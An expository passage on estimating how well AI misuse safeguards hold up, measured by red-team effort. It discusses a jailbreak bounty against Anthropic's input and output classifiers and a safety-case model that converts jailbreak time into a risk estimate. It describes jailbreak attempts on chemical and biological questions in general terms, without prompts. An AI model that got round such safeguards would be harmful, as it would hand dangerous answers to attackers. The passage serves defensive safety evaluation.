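Expert red teams come closer to real attackers, but it is also hard to interpret the result when they find nothing. Bengio and colleagues warn that finding no risks doesn't mean that the risks are low, because results vary with the team, the number of rounds and the testers' access. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that red-teaming is effective at finding vulnerabilities but sometimes misses them.

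### Measuring effort instead

If a determined attacker will eventually succeed, a developer can measure how long that takes. For example, the UK AI Security Institute needed five hours for a biological misuse jailbreak. FAR.AI estimates effort in dollars, which makes more sense when software does the searching.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports a large test of Anthropic's classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to ten dangerous questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000. The researchers estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unrestricted model would give.

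Given no successes in 3,000 hours, the rule of three, applied to time, would put the success rate below one per 1,000 hours. That calculation assumes that every hour has an equal and independent chance of success, but people learn as they work and differ greatly in skill. The system was also an early prototype that refused many harmless requests, so the result doesn't show that a more usable product would have lasted as long.

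Red-team hours are more useful when a developer can compare them with the time attackers are willing to spend. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could do this. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated level.) Experts write a set of requests that someone attempting large-scale harm would need to make. Each red-team member tries to obtain the answers, and the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent. The developer then adds the time users would lose to account bans and extends the curve to longer efforts.

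A further model converts this curve into an estimate of risk. For a project that needs r requests, at Q requests per day, the time required is

r ÷ Q + E(r)

where E(r) is the time spent getting past the safeguards. Suppose a project needs 60 requests at three per day. It takes 20 days without safeguards, and 60 days if getting past them takes another 40. If half of would-be attackers would persist for 20 days but only one in 20 for 60 days, the safeguards stop nine-tenths of those who would otherwise have finished. The developer multiplies the expected number of attempts, their chance of success and the damage from a success, then subtracts the risk that would exist without the AI model.

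Once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, E(r) falls almost to zero for everyone, so Clymer and colleagues have the red team keep working after release, search the internet for new jailbreaks and buy them on black markets. If the estimated risk is heading above the limit, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. In one simulation, risk took three months to cross the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a one-month deadline was short enough. The deadline and the simulation's settings are both examples and are not based on measurements of real attackers.

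The estimate also depends on the red team being at least as capable and motivated as the attackers. Employees with shares may prefer not to delay a release, and bored contractors can record many hours without trying anything new. Clymer and colleagues propose paying for successful attacks and excluding shareholders. They assume the attackers are novices with less than $30,000, so the argument doesn't cover a well-funded group of experts. They call their risk model a toy with highly uncertain inputs and acknowledge that the approach is hard to justify when a few requests can cause serious harm. An attacker who needs only one answer could get it within hours of a jailbreak's publication, long before a developer's one-month deadline to respond.
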